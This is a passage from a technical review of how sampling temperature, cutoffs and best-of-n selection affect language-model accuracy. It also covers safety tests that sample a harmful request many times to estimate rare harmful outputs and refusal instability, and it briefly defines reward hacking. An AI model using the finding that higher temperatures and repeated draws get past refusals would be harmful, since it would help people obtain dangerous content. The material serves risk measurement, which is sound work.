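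The selector was trained on answers from a different model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which may have made it worse at judging unusual answers from Gemma. The experiment did not isolate this cause.

In their headline results at temperature 1.0, the 2-billion-parameter model answered about 22 percent of problems correctly with one try. With 32 candidates, at least one was correct for 60.0 percent of problems (pass@32), but the selector chose a correct answer for only 26.8 percent. The trained selector therefore gained about 5 of a possible 38 percentage points. Reporting only pass@32 would greatly overstate how well this system could perform without an answer key.

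With the 9-billion-parameter model and a selector of the same size, accuracy was higher and the decline at large n was milder. Because the generator and the selector were both larger, we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

Chow and colleagues also fitted a curve for the best number of candidates, n, at each temperature. At temperatures left out of the fit, choosing n from the curve lost almost no accuracy. So temperature and n need tuning together when the selector is imperfect. With a perfect checker, an extra candidate can only help, so n is limited only by the available compute.

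The same group then trained the 2-billion model for best-of-n. Using the imperfect trained selector during training raised accuracy with that selector from 26.8 to 30.8 percent at 32 candidates, but did not significantly improve pass@n. Using the true answers instead raised pass@32 from 60.0 to 67.0 percent, but helped less when the trained selector chose the answer. The group also tested the model trained with the selector at temperatures of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. Low temperatures still gave the best accuracy with that selector, although accuracy fell less at high temperatures than it had before training.

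### Later tests, and a second meaning of temperature

A more recent temperature sweep, in *CarBoN* (2025), found drawbacks at both very low and high temperatures. The paper tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems at sixteen temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6. It compared a majority vote, selection of the highest-scoring candidate, and weighted selection, which usually means adding up the scores of all candidates that reach the same final answer. At very low temperatures, extra candidates improved accuracy little, especially for the vote and weighted selection. High temperatures reduced accuracy, with a sharp drop at 1.6. The paper uses 0.8 for its other experiments.

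The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a small gain from selection can accompany a high final accuracy. Still, the choice of 0.8 suggests that a low temperature isn't always best with a reward model. The two sets used different generators and selectors, and the example with normal scores shows how much depends on the selector's errors.

Other recent work on imperfect selectors mostly varies the number of candidates or the selection rule, not the sampling temperature. It mainly studies reward hacking, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the stage at which stronger selection keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25 percent of the preference labels were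 noise, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-n performance in that experiment got worse beyond 16 candidates.

Drawing more candidates is not necessarily harmful. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate under mild conditions on the generator and the reward model, although it remains vulnerable to reward hacking. Their analysis takes the distribution of candidates as given. Changing the temperature changes that distribution, so best-of-n has to be retuned.

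"Temperature" in this literature can refer to token sampling or to selection, so it helps to check which one a paper means before using its advice. Soft best-of-n selects a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β controls how strongly it favours high scores. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always takes the highest-scoring candidate. This is the same softmax function used in token sampling, applied to the scores of finished answers, and some authors call 1/β the temperature.

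*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows in a mathematical model that this selection temperature has an optimal value when the reward is imperfect. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that, in models that control robots, a moderate β did better than always taking the top score, though no single value was best for every measure and type of error. Neither result shows how to set the temperature at which a language model writes its candidates, but both suggest another remedy, which is to keep the varied candidates and trust the top score less.

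### A ranker that held up from 0.4 to 1.0

In *Top Pass*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rank computer programs by how likely they were to be correct. They trained it mainly to place correct programs above the most convincing wrong ones, rather than to classify every program as right or wrong. On a set of programming-contest problems, using the model's first choice from 200 candidates per task raised DeepSeek-Coder's success rate from 5.2 to 9.7 percent.

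One study of a program ranker sampled its main candidates at temperature 0.8 with a nucleus cutoff of 0.95, and also tested temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The ranker's performance was stable across all four and well above random choice, so a higher temperature doesn't necessarily make a trained selector unreliable. However, the test was brief and covered only moderate temperatures around that of the main experiments. It provides little evidence about a temperature of 1.3, or about essays, whose quality is harder to define than whether a program passes its tests.

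Their results also show that a selector can hurt even at a fixed temperature. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, the ranker raised DeepSeek-Coder's first-choice success from 68.7 to 69.2 percent. But its top five candidates contained a correct program on 79.6 percent of tasks, compared with 81.0 percent for five random ones. This may be because similar programs get similar scores, so a ranker's top five can repeat one mistake. If so, using a reward model to pick a shortlist for human review could remove much of the variety that a higher temperature had added.

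### How far selection moves the output distribution

Papers that compare best-of-n with further training often plot quality against the distance that each method moves the model's output from where it started. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, p is the distribution before selection and q the distribution after it. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical. For best-of-n, many papers use the formula

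log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. It gives 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.62 for 100. Temperature does not appear in it, so it seems to say that equal n means equal distance.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. They assume n independent draws from one distribution, a finite number of possible answers, and no two answers with the same reward. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap between the bound and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The gap is therefore negligible when n²δ is much smaller than 1, in which case the same answer is unlikely to be drawn twice.

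The bound can be far too high when a few answers hold most of the probability. If a model has two equally likely answers and the selector always prefers one of them, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the bound grows without limit as the number of candidates increases. Beirami and colleagues also found the bound to be loose for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as a request for the capital of France, it was already well above the true divergence at about 20 candidates.

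They do not discuss temperature, but two consequences follow. First, lowering the temperature concentrates the distribution, so the formula tends to overstate the distance more. Second, the starting point p is the distribution that produced the candidates, including the effects of temperature and any cutoff, so it is the original model at temperature 1 only if the experimenter sampled at that temperature without a cutoff.

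For example, a model answers a prompt with a single token, X or Y, and gives X a probability of 20 percent at temperature 1. The selector always ranks X above Y, and n is 4.

| Temperature | X before selection | X after selection | KL from the sampled distribution | KL from the model at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 21.5% | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 59.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
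| 2 | 33.3% | 80.2% | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The formula gives 0.64 in all three rows. At temperature 0.5, selection almost exactly restores the original model by undoing the effect of the low temperature. At temperature 2, the distance from the original model is 0.84, which can exceed the formula's upper bound because that bound applies only to the distance from the sampled distribution.

An experimenter who wants the distance from the original model can get it in two parts. The first is the divergence from the sampled distribution. The second is the average, over the selected answers, of

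log(probability under the sampling settings / probability at temperature 1 with no cutoff)

For temperature 2 in the example, the parts are 0.46 and 0.37, which add up to the 0.84 in the table apart from rounding. Both probabilities must cover the whole answer, so for long texts the experimenter sums the tokens' log probabilities. The formula for the first part is usually adequate for long, varied answers, but for short or repetitive ones Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that uses the probability of each selected answer.

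The win rate is how often the selected answer beats a single draw from the same distribution, with ties counted as half. When the reward model that selects the answer is also the judge, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1), or 94 percent for n = 16, and it is close to that whenever ties are rare. This is because, if we draw 17 answers and call 16 of them the candidates and the other the single draw, the best of all 17 is among the candidates with probability 16/17. The result holds at any temperature and for any reward model, even one that scores at random. A high win rate is therefore no evidence of quality when the selector is also the judge.

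### Why a vote needs agreement

A majority vote has no score to exploit, but it succeeds only when the correct answer appears more often than every wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. With 5 draws, a perfect checker finds the correct answer 92 percent of the time, while a vote is right only 32 percent of the time. With 25 draws, the vote is right only 15 percent of the time. If the model instead gave the correct answer 60 percent of the time, the vote would be right 68 percent of the time with 5 draws and 85 percent with 25.

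When a vote over many draws selects the answer, temperature matters only if it changes which answer is most common. Suppose a higher temperature raises the correct answer from 0 to 20 percent of draws on some task, while one wrong answer falls from 100 to 50 percent. With ten draws and a perfect checker, the success rate rises from 0 to 89 percent, but a large vote still picks the wrong answer. On an easier task, the correct answer might fall from 90 to 60 percent of draws, and a large vote would still pick it.

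Some randomness is still useful, because different solutions can lead to the same answer. Imagine a problem for which the single most probable solution, at 20 percent, is wrong. Five other solutions at 10 percent each are correct and agree on the answer, and thirty more at 1 percent each are wrong in thirty different ways. A vote over many draws picks the correct answer, by 50 percent to 20. Now treat each solution as if it were one token and lower the temperature to 0.25. The wrong solution's share rises to 76 percent, and the vote fails. (Real temperature acts on each token in turn, so the actual shares would differ.)

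Voting also helps less at small n. Two draws either agree or tie, so in a comparison with a reward model at n = 2, the vote would show no gain over a single draw at any temperature.

### The best temperatures that Du and colleagues measured

Du and colleagues compared temperatures for 13 models on 200 MATH problems, where they selected answers by voting, and for 13 models on 100 MBPP programming tasks, where they selected programs with unit tests. They call the second method best-of-n, but the unit tests were effectively a perfect checker, so their results don't show which temperature is best for a fallible reward model.

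For each model, they found the range of temperatures that scored within 2 points of the best at 128 candidates. On MATH, where they applied both methods to the same 13 models, the midpoints of these ranges averaged 0.68 for voting and 0.78 for a perfect checker. The difference fits the argument above, but it is only about half the 0.2 step between tested temperatures, so it is a weak guide to setting the temperature for any one model.

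The best temperature varied much more between models than between the two methods. For voting, it was anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 for one version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, but the single value 0.3 for the base model Llama-3.2-3B. Models trained specifically for the task generally did best at higher temperatures. Du and colleagues suggest about 0.9 to 1.1 for such models and 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose ones. Codex-S likewise needed a higher temperature than Codex. A likely reason is that a specialised model puts so little probability on bad tokens that the distribution can be flattened further before the model samples them often.

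The best temperature for a vote also rose with the number of candidates, at least in the Mistral-7B variants examined most closely, though it changed slowly beyond 32 candidates. A temperature tuned at 128 candidates may therefore be too high for a vote among five.

The MATH runs kept only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and the MBPP runs had no cutoff. A difference in the best temperature between the two tests could therefore come from the cutoff as well as from the task and the selector. Comparing 0.68 with 0.78 avoids this problem because both figures come from MATH.

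### Choosing a temperature without labels

Tuning a temperature normally takes tasks with known answers. Du and colleagues propose a method called TURN that does without them. It relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and larger if the probability is more evenly spread. For the three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.44 at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at 1 and 1.02 at 2.

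Averaged over whole answers, entropy rises slowly with temperature at first and then sharply. Du and colleagues attribute the sharp rise to compounding errors, where one bad token makes the next more likely. When they made a model process its own greedy answer at a high temperature, entropy stayed low, so flattening the token distribution does not explain the rise by itself. Entropy jumped only when the model had to continue from tokens it had drawn at that temperature. In their simplified model, an error rate of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^α after an error, where α is greater than 1. With α = 2, a rate of 10 percent becomes 19 percent after one error and 34 percent after two in a row. Good tokens bring the rate back down, but above some temperature errors come too often for it to recover.

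TURN looks for the temperature just before this breakdown:

1. Generate answers to a sample of the tasks at temperatures 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. Compute the average entropy per token at each temperature and take its logarithm.
3. Find the first temperature at which the curve of the logarithm stops bending downwards and starts bending upwards.
4. Use that temperature for a vote, or add 0.1 for best-of-n with a perfect checker.

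The chosen temperature fell within the best range for 12 of the 13 models on MATH and 11 of the 13 on MBPP. On average, it scored 0.3 points below the best temperature on MATH and 0.6 points below it on MBPP. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method needed only 40 answers at each temperature to come within 0.2 points of the best accuracy on average.

A sensible fixed temperature did nearly as well as TURN. Using 0.7 for every model lowered the score on MATH by 0.8 points, and using 0.9 lowered the score on MBPP by 0.9 points. TURN's advantage is about half a point, or one problem out of 200. The big losses came from extreme settings, such as a temperature of 0.1, which lowered the MBPP score by 22.5 points.

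In one of its three misses, TURN chose 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH when the best setting was 0.3, which lowered the score by 1 point. In the other two, it chose 1.0 for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. That was too high for the base model, whose best range was 0.7 to 0.9 (a loss of 2.7 points), and too low for the instruction-tuned model, whose best range was 1.1 to 1.3 (a loss of 1.8 points). The entropy curve evidently does not capture everything that training changes.

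A more basic limitation is that TURN does not account for the selector. It finds the temperature at which the generator's text starts to break down, but a reward model may begin to make bad choices well below that. The added 0.1 comes from experiments with perfect selection. With a reward model like the one Chow and colleagues used, the adjustment would probably have to be downwards. TURN also does not account for n. Its estimate is a reasonable starting point for votes among many candidates, but for reward models it is better treated as the upper limit of the search.

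### Measuring a selector's mistakes from one pool

For a reward model, the safest approach is to tune on tasks where the experimenter can judge true quality, with the selector that the final experiment will use. A single pool of candidates at each temperature is enough to estimate the result for every smaller n. Draw m candidates, score them all, and number them from the lowest score (1) to the highest (m). In a random group of n, candidate i has the highest score with probability

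C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

because the other n − 1 members must all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. Multiplying each candidate's true quality by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected quality of best-of-n. (If several candidates have the same score, put them in random order.)

Suppose a pool has five candidates, ordered from lowest to highest reward, and only the second and fourth are correct. For n = 2, their probabilities of being selected are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the selected answer is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. This is no better than picking one candidate at random, while pass@2 for the same pool is 0.7. For n = 3, the selected answer is correct with probability 0.3, and pass@3 is 0.9. Adding a third candidate therefore raises accuracy with a perfect checker but lowers it with the reward model. Votes have no equally simple formula,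 but their accuracy can be estimated by repeatedly drawing random groups of n from the pool and counting each group's votes.

The temperatures tested should go down to 0.1 or 0.2, since low settings did best in Chow and colleagues' tests. At each temperature, the experimenter can plot the true quality of a single answer, the true quality of the selected answer and pass@n against n. If pass@n keeps rising while the selected answer's quality levels off or falls, the selector is the bottleneck, and a lower temperature, fewer candidates or a better reward model will help more than extra variety.

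When there is no answer key, human ratings or a separate judge can stand in for true quality, as long as the judge does not share the selector's weaknesses. The reward model's average score cannot replace them, because in the example with normal scores it was higher at the worse temperature for every n from 4 upwards.

It also helps to measure the correlation between score and quality separately for each prompt at each temperature, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. A reward model may give high scores to all answers on easy prompts and low scores to all answers on hard ones. Its correlation across the whole test set would then be high, even if its scores did not separate good answers from bad ones on the same prompt.

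## Setting the temperature when repeated draws look for rare harmful outputs

Some safety tests put the same harmful request to a model n times and record a failure if any answer is harmful. This is best-of-n in reverse, with a judge, usually another language model, selecting the worst answer instead of the best. Because these tests estimate a risk, they should use the temperature at which people will use the model, not the one that gives the best score. Harmful answers are often so rare that a small change in their probability has a large effect on the result.

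### One harmful answer is enough

The chance of at least one harmful answer follows the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is now the probability that a single answer is harmful. Suppose a change of temperature moves p from 0.001 to 0.003. The failure rates in percent are:

| | n = 1 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | 63 | over 99.9 |
| p = 0.003 | 0.3 | 26 | 95 | over 99.9 |

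As with pass@k, the change matters most when n is near 1/p. At n = 1 it is very hard to detect. One draw on each of 300 such requests would produce, on average, 0.3 harmful answers at one temperature and 0.9 at the other.

Real test sets mix requests with very different values of p, and temperature can change the mix without changing the average. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 combinations of decoding settings, using two Llama 2 chat models. The share of answers judged harmful stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests, but for more requests it rose from almost zero to slightly above zero, much as Qwen2.5-Coder's correct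 answers seemed to spread over more tasks.

The number of draws can be a confound. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison of two ways of eliciting harmful answers, which scored 89 percent and 31 percent. The first score was based on the worst of 392 answers and the second on a single answer. With 392 draws, even a request with a 1 percent chance of a harmful answer per draw has a 98 percent chance of producing at least one.

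### What one answer at temperature 0 misses

Suppose one request produces a harmful output with probability 0.001 per draw under ordinary sampling, and another with probability 0.003. At temperature 0, both will usually get a refusal. In that case the measured rate is zero for both, regardless of the number of draws.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a test can miss. They gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no attempt to get around safeguards, and compared one greedy answer with 10,000 draws at temperature 1. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one answer that the judge called harmful.

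| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 draws at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

In the greedy test, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 differ by at most two requests. After 10,000 draws, the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 is 47 points. The order can also change with the number of draws: Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after 1,000 draws. The two columns differ in both temperature and number of draws, so they don't show the effect of temperature alone.

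### Refusals that flip

A less compute-intensive way to look for unstable behaviour is to repeat each request a few times and see whether the verdict changes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, using five seeds at each of four temperatures and no probability cutoff. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once.

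| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The last column is higher partly because 20 answers give a label more chances to change than five do. If a request gets an unusual label 1 percent of the time, its label will flip in about 5 percent of five-answer tests and 18 percent of 20-answer tests. Flip rates are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of answers.

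Many of these flips are between a refusal and a hedged answer. The average rate over all 20 answers is 24.9 percent with three labels, but it falls to 17.8 percent if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4 percent if it counts as refusal. The rate also depends on the mix of requests. In Larsen's breakdown by topic, a request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. This was true of 89 percent of copyright requests, 22 percent of hacking requests and none of the self-harm requests.

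Some flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of the requests. The judge ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed. Small differences in GPU arithmetic probably cause some of the remaining flips at temperature 0.

A high flip rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In Larsen's data, flips were most common on average at temperature 1, but full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0 percent. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to engage with the request. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), which covers nine models and about 322,000 answers, also found that instability and harm can change separately. Its measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0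 percent at temperature 1 for vulnerable models, even where the average rate of harmful answers changed only modestly.

Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, because the most common label among three matches the most common label among all 20 about 95 percent of the time. Three answers are a reasonable number for estimating a model's usual verdict, but far too few for finding rare harm. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a set of three includes a harmful answer only about 3 percent of the time.

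### The direction has to be measured

As with correct answers, p at temperature 0 is 0 if the greedy answer is a refusal and 1 if it is harmful. The overall direction of temperature's effect therefore depends on how many requests of each kind there are, how quickly their probabilities change, and n.

The measured effect of temperature on harmful outputs varies between models and tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 and found that average harmfulness always rose for models based on Llama, with no discernible effect for those based on Mistral. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that the failure rate of Gemma 3N E4B rose from 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to 7.6 percent at temperature 1. In a second test, on about 90 other requests, the rates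 for Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B were roughly stable between 0 and 0.8, while the rate for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8 to 3 percent.

At least three of the five points by which GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell must have come from a reduction in gibberish rather than from safer answers. Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and at temperature 0 only 1.7 percent of the model's answers failed in any other way. Counting gibberish also changes the comparison between models. At temperature 0, Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when gibberish counted, and 4.3 times as often when only harmful answers counted.

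Refusals weaken more clearly at higher temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters at temperature 2, with cutoffs that kept the text coherent. When the greedy answer was a refusal, a single draw was still a coherent refusal 91.9 percent of the time on average. But in ten draws, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of these requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Not all of these answers are safety failures, because about half of the test requests were ones a model should answer, and models sometimes refuse those too.

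Most of these models are small, and even among them the effect of temperature differs in sign. Evaluators testing a new model for safety therefore can't assume that temperature will have the same effect as it did in an older model or for a different kind of harm.

### The judge's mistakes also accumulate

When one flagged answer is enough for a failure, the judge has n chances to raise a false alarm. If it catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the reported failure rate for a request is

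1 − (1 − ps − (1 − p)f)^n

Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. With 100 draws, the reported rate is 67 percent for p = 0.001 and 73 percent for p = 0.003, although the true rates are 10 and 26 percent. The judge's errors inflate the reported risk and hide most of the temperature effect.

Two judges can give very different failure rates for the same answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the same wording, at temperature 0.8. A keyword test, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, gave a failure rate of 100 percent. A judge model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 50 percent. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the keyword test probably counted harmless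 text as harmful. But Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check the 50 percent against.

Judge errors could also inflate the 10,000-draw results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of requests would count as failures even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo-3-7B's failure rate was 17.9 percent, which suggests that the judge made far fewer errors than this on Olmo's answers, but its error rate may differ for other models.

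The judge's error rate can also differ between temperatures. If it often mistakes incoherent text for compliance, a higher temperature will appear to increase harm. Because flagged answers are usually few, people can read all of them, or a random sample, at each temperature. They should also read some unflagged answers to estimate how many harmful ones the judge misses.

### From few draws to many

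With a pool of m draws per request, the pass@k formula of Chen and colleagues estimates the failure rate for any n up to m. Larger n requires extrapolation, and a pool with no harmful answers justifies very little extrapolation. If 100 draws contain no harmful answer, the probability p that a single draw is harmful could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 1,000 draws would almost certainly contain a harmful answer. In general, the 95 percent upper limit on p after m draws with no harmful answer is about 3/m.

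As with pass@k, the averaging over requests has to come last, so the extrapolation needs a separate estimate of p for each request.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of those estimates with importance sampling. They draw answers from a version of the model that they have altered to produce harmful answers more often, and give each harmful answer the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

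The sum of the weights divided by the number of draws is an unbiased estimate of p. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the altered one, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model. In 500 draws, the altered model gives about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. The original model would probably have produced none. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

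The numerator has to use the temperature and cutoffs of interest, so the estimate applies only to those settings. It also applies only to one wording of the request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites could change p by several orders of magnitude.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over the number of different requests, not the number of draws from one request. They estimate p for each request in a small sample, take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line between log n and

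−log(−log Q(n))

where Q(n) is the value of p that one request in n exceeds. Suppose that Q is 0.001 at n = 100 and 0.01 at n = 1,000. On a straight line, −log Q shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in n. The forecast for Q is therefore about 0.05 at n = 10,000 and 0.13 at n = 100,000.

In tests of four Claude models on dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues warn that the forecasts are sensitive to which requests are sampled, since they depend on only ten values.

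Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across many requests, assuming one draw per request at temperature 1. Their method assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. It also defines p for one fixed distribution of answers, so temperature is not a variable in the forecast. A forecast for temperature 0.7, or for a service with a nucleus cutoff, needs new estimates of p under those settings.

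### Which temperature to use

An evaluation of ordinary risk should use the settings that users will get, including the temperature, cutoffs, system prompt and answer length. Broadwater limited the main comparison to 0.8 because higher settings seemed less typical of deployment. That is a sensible default when the real setting is unknown, but a product that runs at 1.0 should be tested at 1.0. The test should also include any safeguard that changes decoding. Howard and colleagues propose one that first checks whether the greedy answer is a refusal and, if so, returns it. For the requests it catches, repeated tries return essentially the same refusal, so testing the model without the safeguard would overstate the risk.

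The choice of n should also match actual use. If many people each ask once, the expected number of harmful answers is the number of requests times p, the average probability that a single answer is harmful. For one person who keeps trying, n should be the number of tries that person is likely to make, and the relevant figure is the chance of at least one harmful answer in those n tries.

Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products because verdicts are more stable at those settings, but verdicts are also perfectly stable for a model that always gives a harmful answer. An operator should choose a low temperature only after confirming by measurement that it lowers the rate of harm.

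When users can set the temperature themselves, as with downloadable models, an evaluation needs to test the whole range they can reach as well as the deployment setting, with the same number of draws at each temperature. Where a hosted service fixes the settings, such a sweep provides little evidence about what its users could obtain. The highest failure rate at any single temperature can underestimate what a user who controls the temperature could obtain, because the most harmful temperature may differ between requests. To allow for this, the experimenter can find the temperature with the highest p for each request and then estimate p again from fresh draws, since the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Pooling 100 draws from each of six temperatures and counting a request as a failure if any answer is harmful would give a 600-draw failure rate, which is not comparable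 with the rate from 100 draws at the deployment setting.

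## Nucleus, top-k and min-p cutoffs, and the defaults that apply them unasked

A rare answer, whether harmful or correct, can appear in a large sample only if the decoding settings allow every token in it. Temperature makes an improbable token rarer or more common without ruling it out, so enough draws can still produce it. A cutoff gives the tokens it excludes zero probability, so no number of draws will produce them.

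Suppose a correct answer depends on one token that has probability 0.03 at temperature 1, while a wrong token has the other 0.97. If the model draws the right token, it always completes the answer correctly. The table gives the percentage of sets of n draws that contain at least one correct answer.

| Settings | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cutoff | 3 | 26 | 95 | over 99.9 |
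| Temperature 0.5, no cutoff | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 62 |
| Temperature 1, nucleus cutoff of 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nucleus cutoff keeps only the wrong token, because that token alone holds more than 0.95 of the probability. A min-p of 0.05 would do the same, because the right token is 3.1 percent as probable as the wrong one. Top-k with k = 50 would keep both.

A cutoff can also make temperature look far more important than it is. If the software applies the temperature first, the cutoff excludes the right token until the temperature reaches about 1.18, where the wrong token's share falls below 0.95. With 100 draws, the success rate is then 0 percent at temperature 1.1 and 99.5 percent at 1.2. Without the cutoff, the rates are 98.4 and 99.5 percent. The Codex experiments used a nucleus cutoff of 0.95 at every temperature, so a similar effect may account for part of the benefit seen from higher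 temperatures at 100 samples.

Most correct answers can be reached in several ways, so a cutoff more often changes the chance of success than reduces it to zero. But if some tasks in a test set require a token that the cutoff excludes, pass@k levels off below 100 percent, and a reader may mistake the limit set by the cutoff for a limit of the model.

### Why cutoffs help at high temperatures

A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and at most steps nearly all of them are wrong. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but the risk of sampling one adds up over a long answer. If this tail of bad tokens holds 0.1 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer has a 61 percent chance of containing none of them. That chance falls to 0.7 percent if a higher temperature raises the tail to 1 percent.

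Whether removing the tail is worth the loss of rare good tokens depends on n. Suppose a test set has two tasks. An answer to the first is correct if it contains no tail token. An answer to the second must also contain the token of probability 0.03. A cutoff that removes both the tail and the rare token always solves the first task and never the second, so it scores 50 percent at every n. Without the cutoff, a 0.1 percent tail gives a score of 31 percent for one draw, 52 percent for four and 92 percent for 100. With a 1 percent tail, the score is only 25 percent for 100 draws. The cutoff is better for a few draws or at a high temperature, but worse for many draws at a moderate temperature.

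An experimenter should tune the cutoff, like the temperature, on held-out tasks at the planned n. Orly and colleagues note that their method for dividing draws among several temperatures can also divide them among several min-p values.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p to the research literature, measured how much cutoffs help as temperature rises. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K grade-school math problems that Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, answered correctly.

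| Temperature | No cutoff | Nucleus, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| 1.0 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 48.4 | 67.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The cutoffs make almost no difference at temperature 0.5, but at 1.5 the model is nearly useless without one. Greedy decoding scored 84.9 percent, at least as high as any score in the table. The cutoffs limit the damage from a high temperature, but we can't tell from these single-answer scores whether a high temperature is worth using for best-of-n.

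The paper's closest test of that question used majority voting with Mistral 7B, another small open model. Across 20 combinations of settings for each cutoff, min-p gave a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity than the nucleus rule. But Nguyen, Baker and colleagues measured diversity only among correct answers, and that kind of diversity does not help a checker or a vote, so the accuracy result matters more here.

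### Temperature before or after the cutoff

As the earlier three-token example showed, a cutoff applied before the temperature removes the same tokens at every temperature, while one applied afterwards does not. Which order gives more variety depends on the temperature. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.03 at temperature 1. A nucleus cutoff of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.1 happen to give the same results here:

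| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
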